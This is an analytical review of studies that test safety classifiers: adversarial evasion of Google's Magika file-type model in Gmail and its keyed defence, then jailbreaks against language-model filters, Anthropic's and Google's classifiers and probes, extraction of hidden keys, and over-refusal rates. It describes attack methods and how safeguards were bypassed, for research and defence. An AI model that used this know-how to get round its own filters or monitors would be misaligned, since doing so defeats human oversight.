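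Thirteen bytes make up 0.85 per cent of what Magika reads, even in a file of several megabytes. The network's design may also contribute to the weakness. It keeps only the strongest response from each unit, so one unusual chunk can change the values that determine the answer.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the number of changed bytes is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. A comment can be almost any length, and nobody who opens the file will see it. The count also seems to leave out any rearrangement of the file that made room for the changes. The count is more useful for comparing defences.

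The 90 per cent figure also isn't the share of malware that got through Gmail, which the study didn't measure. Most of the 1,130 test files were probably harmless, because Magika's creators had excluded every VirusTotal file that an antivirus product flagged. They excluded these files because malware often disguises its contents. Magika was therefore trained mostly on harmless files, although one of its uses is to route malicious ones.

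### Surrogates that differ from the target

In the next tests, the attacker knew Magika's architecture and training method and could collect similar files, but didn't have the production model's parameters. Nasr and colleagues gathered 20 million files to train surrogate models for this attacker.

The closest surrogate had the same architecture as the target but a different random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training files. Attacks computed on it with ten changed bytes succeeded against the target 35 per cent of the time, compared with nearly every time when the attacker had the target's exact parameters. Some of the drop may come from the surrogate's training data, which was similar to the target's but not identical.

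So a surrogate can match the target's architecture and still miss more than half of the successful attacks. This fits Katzir and Elovici's finding that surrogates with different starting parameters often give different predictions of which attacks will transfer. A researcher who retrains a company's published architecture could therefore greatly underestimate how vulnerable the company's own model is to an attacker who has its parameters.

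Attackers can regain much of the lost effectiveness by training more surrogate models and looking for changes that fool all of them at once. Adding even one more surrogate helped considerably. With enough surrogates, the attack became almost as effective as one that used the model's exact parameters.

Giving a single surrogate a different architecture from Magika's caused a further notable drop in transfer, as in the 72-model experiment by Alecci and colleagues. The team varied the filter width and used between one and four convolutional layers and between one and four fully connected layers, requiring every surrogate to reach at least 95 per cent accuracy. Combining surrogates with varied architectures again made the attack stronger. All of these networks were variations on Magika, however, so the experiment provides little evidence about surrogates of an entirely different type.

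Attacks from a single surrogate transferred much less often when the target had the same architecture but different preprocessing. The target still read 1,536 bytes in three segments, but from secret positions up to a few hundred bytes away from the usual ones. If the first segment starts at byte 200, the model never reads a change at byte 50. A shift can also group the bytes into different chunks.

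Nasr and colleagues then trained up to 4,096 surrogates with randomly chosen positions, which raised the success rate above 90 per cent. An attacker who could see how the target classified test files could work out the likely positions and would need fewer surrogates. This would probably be harder with Gmail, since the sender doesn't see Magika's classification.

A researcher who copied Gmail's neural network perfectly but guessed these positions wrong might conclude that the production model was robust. Such mistakes could be common, since most of the papers Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed tested a model on its own.

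Training so many surrogates is expensive, but a well-funded attacker could do it. Magika's original training run took almost seven days on one graphics card. At that rate, one card would need about 77 years to train 4,096 surrogates. But the run made 30 passes through the data, and the model was already very accurate after the first few. If one pass of about five and a half hours were enough to train a useful surrogate, 100 cards could train all 4,096 in under ten days. Nobody has tested whether surrogates trained this briefly would work as well.

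### Defences and their cost

Google wanted a defence that kept the production model accurate and let the company publish a version of Magika. Nasr and colleagues first tried adversarial training on a private model, using files altered to fool the public one. The more bytes they allowed the training attack to change, the less accurate the private model became on unaltered files.

| Bytes changed in training | Accuracy on unaltered files |
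|---|---:|
| None | 99% |
| 10 | 97% |
| 15 | Below 90% |

The model resisted small attacks, but attackers almost always succeeded when they changed more bytes than had been changed in the training examples. The fall in accuracy from 99 to 97 per cent is also serious at Gmail's scale. It means two billion more mistakes for every 100 billion files, if real attachments resemble the test files. The team didn't pursue this defence.

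Another approach, called similarity unpairing, leaves the production model alone and makes the public model a worse surrogate. Starting from a copy of the production model, the company trains the public version to minimise

error on files + λ · gradient similarity

The similarity term is high when the gradients of the two models point in the same direction, which means a change that fools one probably fools the other. The weight λ sets how much this term counts relative to accuracy. The public model stayed accurate, and attacks computed on it alone transferred less often. But an attacker who knew about the method could train more models in the same way and attack them all together, which again made transfer much easier.

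The defence Gmail adopted scrambles the input with a secret key. It divides the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and passes each block through one round of AES, a standard encryption method. The production model learns to identify file types from the scrambled bytes. Full encryption uses many rounds, so changing a single bit changes the whole block unpredictably, and a neural network could learn little from the result. One round leaves enough of the original pattern for the model to stay accurate. Accuracy fell sharply with more rounds.

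To test the defence, the team trained 512 surrogates with different keys and seeds and looked for changes that fooled all of them. When the attack changed 50 bytes, it succeeded against the production model 20 per cent of the time. Hiding the positions of the three segments had failed because an attacker could try enough of the plausible choices. A secret key has far too many possible values for an attacker to do the same, and models trained with the wrong keys were poor surrogates.

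The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. It requires far less computation than adversarial training and reduces accuracy far less. However, the key becomes part of the model, so Google would have to retrain the model with a new key if the old one leaked.

The 20 per cent may include errors unrelated to transfer, since changing many bytes at random also caused errors in the defended model. Heavy noise caused a similar problem in the tests of cloud image services. Nasr and colleagues claim that access to the public model doesn't help an attacker against a model defended in this way. To support that, they would need to show that the transfer attack does no better than random changes of the same size, but they don't separate the two effects in the 20 per cent figure.

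The defence also doesn't stop every attacker. Someone with the key and the production parameters could still compute an attack directly. In the team's tests, querying the defended model to find weaknesses worked better than transfer, but required many queries. Nasr and colleagues present the defence as a way to make attacks on Magika hard enough that it is no longer the weakest part of the system, and the evidence supports this more modest aim.

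### One file sent through Gmail

The success rates so far are for the file-type model alone. To show that fooling it could defeat the whole system, Nasr and colleagues sent one malicious PDF through Gmail. They chose a file from VirusTotal that popular antivirus products missed, so that signatures wouldn't stop it, altered it to fool both Magika and the older file-type tools, and removed its ".pdf" extension. The message arrived in a second account the team controlled, and the attachment opened normally on a computer running Ubuntu Linux.

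Removing the extension was necessary because other parts of Gmail check it. Gmail rejects a file named "sample.exe" at upload, and it appeared to send any file with a ".pdf" extension to the PDF scanner, regardless of how Magika classified it. An attack that fooled only Magika would therefore have failed with an ordinary PDF attachment. Without the extension, the file may not open on some victims' computers, and some people may be less willing to try opening it.

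The demonstration also lacks an important control. To show that the altered bytes got the file through, the team needed to send the same file without its extension but with its original bytes.

| File sent | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Original bytes, with ".pdf" | Appeared to go to the PDF scanner, but no verdict given |
| Original bytes, no extension | None |
| Altered bytes, no extension | Delivered |

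The only statement about the original file is in a caption to a diagram of the attack, which says Gmail would have sent the file to the correct scanner and detected it as malicious. The study gives no test result for this. If Gmail would have delivered the original file too, fooling Magika made no difference. That is a real possibility, because the team deliberately chose a file that other products had missed, and Gmail's PDF scanner may have missed it too.

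Google's engineers could presumably see which scanner received the file and what it decided, so the team may have had better evidence than it published. Google also deployed a defence, which suggests that it took the weakness seriously, although a defence with so little overhead might have been worth adding anyway. The study clearly shows that small changes could make Gmail's file-type model misclassify a file. The evidence that these changes caused Gmail to deliver an attachment it would otherwise have blocked is much weaker, and a single file can't show how often that would happen.

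### What the study needed and what outsiders can repeat

Very few research teams could have done this study. The team got Gmail's permission before testing the production system, received the test files from Magika's creators, several of whom were co-authors, and worked with Google engineers to deploy the defence. The Gmail team also approved publication. Wan and colleagues recommend this kind of joint study, but as is usual with such studies, readers depend on the company's account of its own system.

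Outsiders can still check part of the work by downloading a released model, altering files and seeing whether it misclassifies them. The team says it has released the code for its defence, although the GitHub page for Google's Magika doesn't mention the keyed preprocessing.

The rest of the study is harder to reproduce. Nasr and colleagues have withheld the attack code to keep criminals from using it, but invite universities to request access. They couldn't share the training data because it is proprietary. Outsiders could collect similar files from GitHub and VirusTotal, but they would have to train hundreds of surrogate models to reproduce the tests of the stronger attacks.

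Nobody outside Google can repeat the Gmail demonstration, because the production model now uses a secret key and different parameters. If an outsider tried the same attack today and failed, they couldn't tell whether the keyed preprocessing, another filter or the PDF scanner had stopped it. The missing control test will therefore probably not become available unless Google publishes it.

The public model has also changed. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), which appeared a few weeks after the conference, describes a version that recognises more than 200 file types. It reports improvements in speed and accuracy but no tests against attackers. The figures from Nasr and colleagues apply to the earlier version, which recognised 113 types, and the new one could be more or less robust.

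### Whether to release a production model

The strongest argument against releasing a production model is that the attack worked much less often without the exact parameters, unless the attacker paid to train more surrogates. The published architecture and training method also help an attacker build those surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues found that attackers gained little from knowing that a defence exists, but revealing the parameters clearly helps them much more.

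Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the release may make attacks easier, but argue that it also lets researchers study a real system and develop better defences. Their own study is only partial evidence for this, because Google's staff could have tested an unreleased model in the same way. The benefit should be greater for people outside the company. *MimeLens* (2026), for example, compares new file-type models with Magika and concludes that Magika is still the better choice for collections of mainly media files, while the new models suit structured text. This work is about accuracy, not attacks, but it wouldn't have been possible if Magika had been kept secret.

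The release also helps organisations that can't build such a tool. By November 2025, people were downloading Magika more than a million times a month, according to Google. VirusTotal and abuse.ch, a service that shares information about malware, also use it. But these users may now be more exposed than Gmail, because anyone who runs the downloaded model unchanged is using parameters that every attacker can get and doesn't have Gmail's secret key.

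Keeping Magika secret wouldn't have stopped attackers from disguising file types. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2025) reports 30 files from real attacks that were valid in two or more formats at once, and found that existing detection tools couldn't identify such files reliably. Attackers can make these files without knowing a neural network's parameters. Fratantonio and colleagues left Magika's performance on such files to later research.

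The best choice for a company in Google's position is probably to publish a useful model but run a different one in production, with a secret key or something equally hard to guess. Other users would lose little of the benefit, and attackers would no longer have an exact copy of the production model. Running the published parameters in production is hard to justify if a private version takes so few extra resources.

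But this arrangement also brings back much of the gap between academic and industrial models. Gmail's defence works by making the public Magika a poor surrogate for the production model, which hinders honest researchers as much as attackers. A researcher who finds a new weakness in the public version needs Google's help to learn whether Gmail has it too.

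## Language models and the safeguards around them

Anyone can send a prompt to a commercial language model and read the reply, so researchers can test the same model that customers use. By contrast, someone who emails an attachment never sees how Gmail classified it. Researchers still usually can't see the language model's architecture or the filters around it, and they may not know when the company changes either one.

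Much of this research concerns jailbreaks, prompts written to get answers that the model's developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak can fail because the model refuses, because a filter blocks the prompt, or because a filter blocks the answer. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the whole chain as

Filter(Model(Filter(P)))

where P is the prompt. The attack succeeds only if both filters let the text through and the answer is harmful. Xin and colleagues point out that earlier studies attacked the model alone, so their success rates may be too high for products that have filters.

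### Filters that researchers can download

Several companies have published the parameters of their filters, including those of Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. These filters are language models that the companies trained further to judge whether text is safe. *TRACE* (2026) lists versions with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters. Meta trained the first Llama Guard on 13,997 examples, while Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million.

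The same filter can behave differently from one study to the next. Because gpt-oss-safeguard comes without a default policy, *AprielGuard* (2025) tested it with rules written for that comparison, and another team might write stricter ones.

Xin and colleagues tested six filters on 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on the same topics. Two of the filters were commercial models from OpenAI, its moderation service and the general-purpose model o3. The times come from a separate set of jailbreak attempts.

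| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Seconds per sample |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0.219 |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.028 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 0.455 |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.030 |

(The text of the study gives some of these times in milliseconds, which would make the filters a thousand times faster.)

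PromptGuard flagged every request, so its near-perfect record against jailbreaks doesn't show that it can tell them from harmless requests. This also weakens the study's main finding, that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak, since a filter that blocks everything would make that finding true. The results for o3 are better evidence. In almost every test, o3 missed fewer than one in ten jailbreak attempts, though a company might not accept its cost or its false alarms.

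The false-alarm rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the harmless requests were about subjects such as the history of bombs. But people in some professions deal with such subjects every day. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that a small version of Llama Guard blocked 6.4 per cent of harmless clinical questions, while Google's ShieldGemma blocked 1.3 per cent. Both blocked more than 98 per cent of the harmful ones.

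Llama Guard did much worse in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which used 1,445 prompts from 12 categories of attack. Versions of Llama Guard detected only 4.5 to 21.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, while the best filter in the study, a version of Qwen3Guard, classified 85.3 per cent of all the prompts correctly. The two studies used different prompts and perhaps different versions of Llama Guard, so a company can't assume that either 96 or 4.5 per cent is the filter's detection rate in its own product.

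Adding more safeguards to a product doesn't necessarily protect it better. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares seven safeguards, including a filter model of this kind. Without any safeguard, 74 per cent of attacks succeeded. The filter model reduced this to 3 per cent and another safeguard reduced it to 65 per cent, while the other five made no clear difference.

The same experiment had a measurement problem that could affect many studies. Another language model graded the answers, and it refused to grade 240 of the 8,003 it received. Most refusals involved the more successful of two families of attack. Counting these refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rates by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence.

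### Anthropic's classifiers

Companies have described some of the safeguards on their own products. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built two filters against requests for help with weapons:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list in plain language of what is allowed (explaining school chemistry, for example) and what is not (acquiring restricted chemicals).
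2. A language model without safety training writes prompts and answers for each category. Other software translates and rephrases them to add variety.
3. Two language models learn from these examples, one to judge prompts and the other to judge answers.

The answer classifier produces a new score with every token (a word or part of a word), so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

The study's best-known results come from two different versions of the system.

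| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Tested by | About 183 active participants, for an estimated 4,720 hours | Automated attacks |
| Result | No report answered all ten target questions in at least half the detail of an unrestricted model | Under 5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers |
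| Refusals | About 44% of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without the classifiers |
| Extra computation | Not reported alongside the human test | 23.7% |

People tested the prototype for thousands of hours, but it refused far too many requests to be usable. The later, usable version was tested only against automated attacks. The later method refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic when Sharma and colleagues applied it to the prototype's wider range of subjects. The 0.38 per cent figure is also fairly uncertain, because it represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

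Anthropic's next design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt because some harmful answers look harmless on their own. It needed 50 per cent more computation than the older pair. The researchers then put a classifier that needs less computation in front of it, so that the exchange classifier read only suspicious exchanges.

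In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. As a language model reads and writes, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The probe calculates

p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

where ψ is the activations, W and b are learned numbers, and σ turns the result into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The probe costs almost nothing because the model has to compute its activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate filter with four billion parameters would need about eight billion.

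The probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the probe's and the classifier's scores, giving the probe's slightly more weight. The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| Design | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Traffic refused |
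|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report a fortyfold reduction in compute relative to the exchange classifier. Relative to the older pair of classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. If the older pair added the 23.7 per cent reported in 2025, the new system would add less than 1 per cent, although the models have changed since then.

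How much refusals improved also depends on the comparison. The final system flagged 0.05 per cent of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a month-long trial ending on 1 January 2026. This is far below the 0.38 per cent from 2025, but only about a third below the 0.073 per cent for the older design in the new study, and higher than the rates for the two intermediate designs. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so the share of traffic wrongly flagged could be lower than 0.05 per cent.

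The evidence that the final design is the most robust is weaker than the evidence on its cost. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities. Even if the final design were no better, that many attempts would produce one or none by chance about 12 per cent of the time. The classifiers also protected different Claude models, and the target questions and rewards changed between some of the tests.

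A universal jailbreak was a single strategy that obtained detailed answers to all eight questions. No participant found one for the final system. The paid testers didn't find one for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the paid programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A company that relied only on its paid testers would have overestimated the security of the two-stage system.

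### Google DeepMind's probes

Google uses probes too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. A basic probe failed badly on long prompts because it averages its scores over the whole prompt, so thousands of harmless tokens dilute the score of a short harmful request.

Suppose ten consecutive tokens in a 100,000-token prompt score 5 each and the rest score −1. The average score is −0.9994, so the prompt looks harmless. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests instead calculates a weighted average for each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which here is 5.

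They compared both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

| Error | Basic probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

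An academic who used the basic probe to represent Google's safeguards could conclude that probes are useless on long prompts. The selected probe's design let it handle long prompts after training only on short ones. Training an older type of probe on long prompts also fixed the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, and a less well-equipped laboratory couldn't do it.

The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers. Like the malware detector OBELISK, the combined system uses two thresholds, so the probe decides the clear cases and sends uncertain ones to the language model. Sending about 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either method alone. The main error measure counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a company with other priorities might choose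 differently. Kramár and colleagues warn that the uncertainty ranges of many of the methods overlap.

These false-alarm rates come from test sets, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's refusal rate on real traffic. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes now in Gemini, but the production probes may use a different design or threshold.

Anthropic's and Google's probes also create a difference between industrial and academic systems that researchers can't remove by using downloadable filters. Llama Guard takes text as input, so researchers can use it with any model. A probe takes as input the activations of the model it protects, which Anthropic and Google don't give to customers. Researchers can build probes for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but they can't simply apply a probe trained on one model to another.

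### Unclear versions and stand-in models

Researchers can avoid some uncertainty by recording exactly which model they tested. *Chasing Shadows* examined 72 papers and found that 53 didn't identify the model precisely enough and another nine gave incomplete details. None of these 62 papers discussed the problem. Only five of the 34 papers that extended their conclusions to untested models discussed doing so.

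The reviewers then ran experiments to see how much these habits matter. In the first, they repeated a method for detecting hate speech whose original paper said only that it used "GPT-4". They tried three dated GPT-4 models. The oldest caught 82 per cent of the hateful posts, the next 41 per cent, and the newest 62 per cent. The newer models applied a stricter definition of hate, so anyone who repeated the experiment with a different model from the one in the original paper might think the method had failed.

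In the second experiment, the reviewers gave each model, commercial or open-weight, a secret key and an instruction not to reveal it. They then made 1,000 attempts to extract the key from each model, using 16 kinds of attack. For the open-weight models, they compared the full version with compressed versions that store each parameter in fewer bits. Compressed versions need less memory, so they appeal to researchers with limited hardware.

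| Model | Versions tested | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 3 dated | 0.10% | 1.01% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3 dated | 1.81% | 2.31% |
| GPT-4 | 2 dated | 8.05% | 9.56% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2 dated | 4.63% | 16.11% |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 compression levels, 2 distributors | 1.61% | 29.59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 compression levels | 10.04% | 32.33% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 7 compression levels, 2 distributors | 14.29% | 70.41% |

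The newer version of GPT-3.5 Turbo was more vulnerable than the older one, so an update can make a model less secure. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4 is small enough to be chance. Compression did not consistently make models more or less vulnerable. The most compressed version of Llama 3.1 was the weakest, but the version with eight bits per parameter resisted more attacks than the full model. Attacks on four-bit CodeLlama succeeded 15 per cent of the time with one distributor's copy and 58 per cent with another's.

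These models are old, and keeping a secret key is only one kind of task, but anyone testing a current service still faces this problem. Researchers can return to the same model by requesting the version released on a given date, but the company may still change the filters in front of it.

### Open-weight models and commercial services in one test

Xin and colleagues applied the same attacks to five open-weight models and two commercial ones, and the commercial models fell in the middle of the range. Without added filters, an automated attack called PAIR succeeded on 16 per cent of requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 94 per cent to Mistral 7B, both open-weight models, compared with 54 per cent for GPT-4o and 56 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo. Another attack, TAP, succeeded on 31 per cent of requests to Llama and 98 per cent to Mistral, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 66 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo.

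So a researcher who used Llama 3.1 as a stand-in would have underestimated the risk to the commercial models, and one who used Mistral would have overestimated it. The direction of the error is hard to predict just from knowing that a model is open-weight.

Adding Llama Guard cut the success rate of TAP attacks on GPT-4 Turbo from 66 per cent to at most 21 per cent, the share of attempts that got past both filtering stages. Xin and colleagues added these filters themselves, and OpenAI's own safeguards may work differently. Not all the attacks were designed to get past filters, so an attacker who adapted to a specific filter might do better.

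Some figures in the study can't be right. In one test on GPT-4 Turbo, a filter caught 57 per cent of the prompts at the first stage, so at most 43 per cent could have passed both stages, but the study reports 50 per cent. The large differences between models are more trustworthy than any single pass rate.

More recent evidence on open-weight models comes from Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. MLCommons is an organisation that develops shared tests for AI. The team sent eight models 264 harmful requests, first directly and then with known jailbreaks applied, and calculated the

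resilience gap = share of safe answers without jailbreaks − share of safe answers with jailbreaks

Unsafe answers rose by an average of 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent. For the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer, the average increase was about 21 points. If the overall average weights all models equally, the average increase for the five larger models must have been about zero. A researcher who tested only the smaller models would have expected a serious weakness that the larger ones didn't have on average.

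Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused for that reason, or failed to understand the altered requests. The automated graders also tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, which could have affected either half of the comparison. Maple and colleagues tested only eight models, so they treat the difference between small and large ones as tentative.

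None of the eight was a commercial service with its own filters. Maple and colleagues expect such services to do better than models alone, and to do best when the underlying model is also robust, but neither prediction has been tested on this benchmark yet.

### Access beyond the public service

An evaluator who can switch safeguards on and off can learn much more than a customer can. Sharma and colleagues did this with a sample of prompts from Anthropic's human testers.

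| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| Model without safety training | About 16% |
| Model with safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and prompt classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, prompt classifier and answer classifier | 0.5% |

A customer sees only the last configuration and might credit the model's training for a result that came almost entirely from the classifiers. Testing without the classifiers also shows what an attacker would gain if one failed. Even the first figure is low, probably because many testers changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards.

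Paid testing programmes offer outsiders less than this, but more than an ordinary account does. For the 2025 prototype, Anthropic received 800 applications, invited 405 people, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. It described the system's architecture to the testers and, for most of the programme, told them which of their answers had passed the grading threshold. In threat-modelling terms, they had limited knowledge of the system.

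The programme revealed an error in the software around the classifiers that testing the classifiers alone would have missed. The error meant users could receive up to 128 more tokens after the answer classifier had flagged harmful content. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to this error.

Government bodies have also had access. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and FAR.AI, a research organisation, for attacking various versions of the newer system. The acknowledgement doesn't include the testers' results or specify which parts of the system they could inspect or switch off.

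Under the policy that Maple and colleagues followed, a provider could decline to have its results published if its licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking. None of the eight open-weight models in their study had such a ban, but a commercial provider that did could keep a poor result out of the comparison.

Evaluators also withhold information. Maple and colleagues don't publish their attack prompts and code, partly because criminals could use them and partly because developers could train a model to pass the test without making it more robust in general. They reserve the full records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. By the time of publication, a member organisation of MLCommons had reviewed the attack code. Other researchers can read the scoring rules and the graders' error rates, but can't rerun the benchmark.
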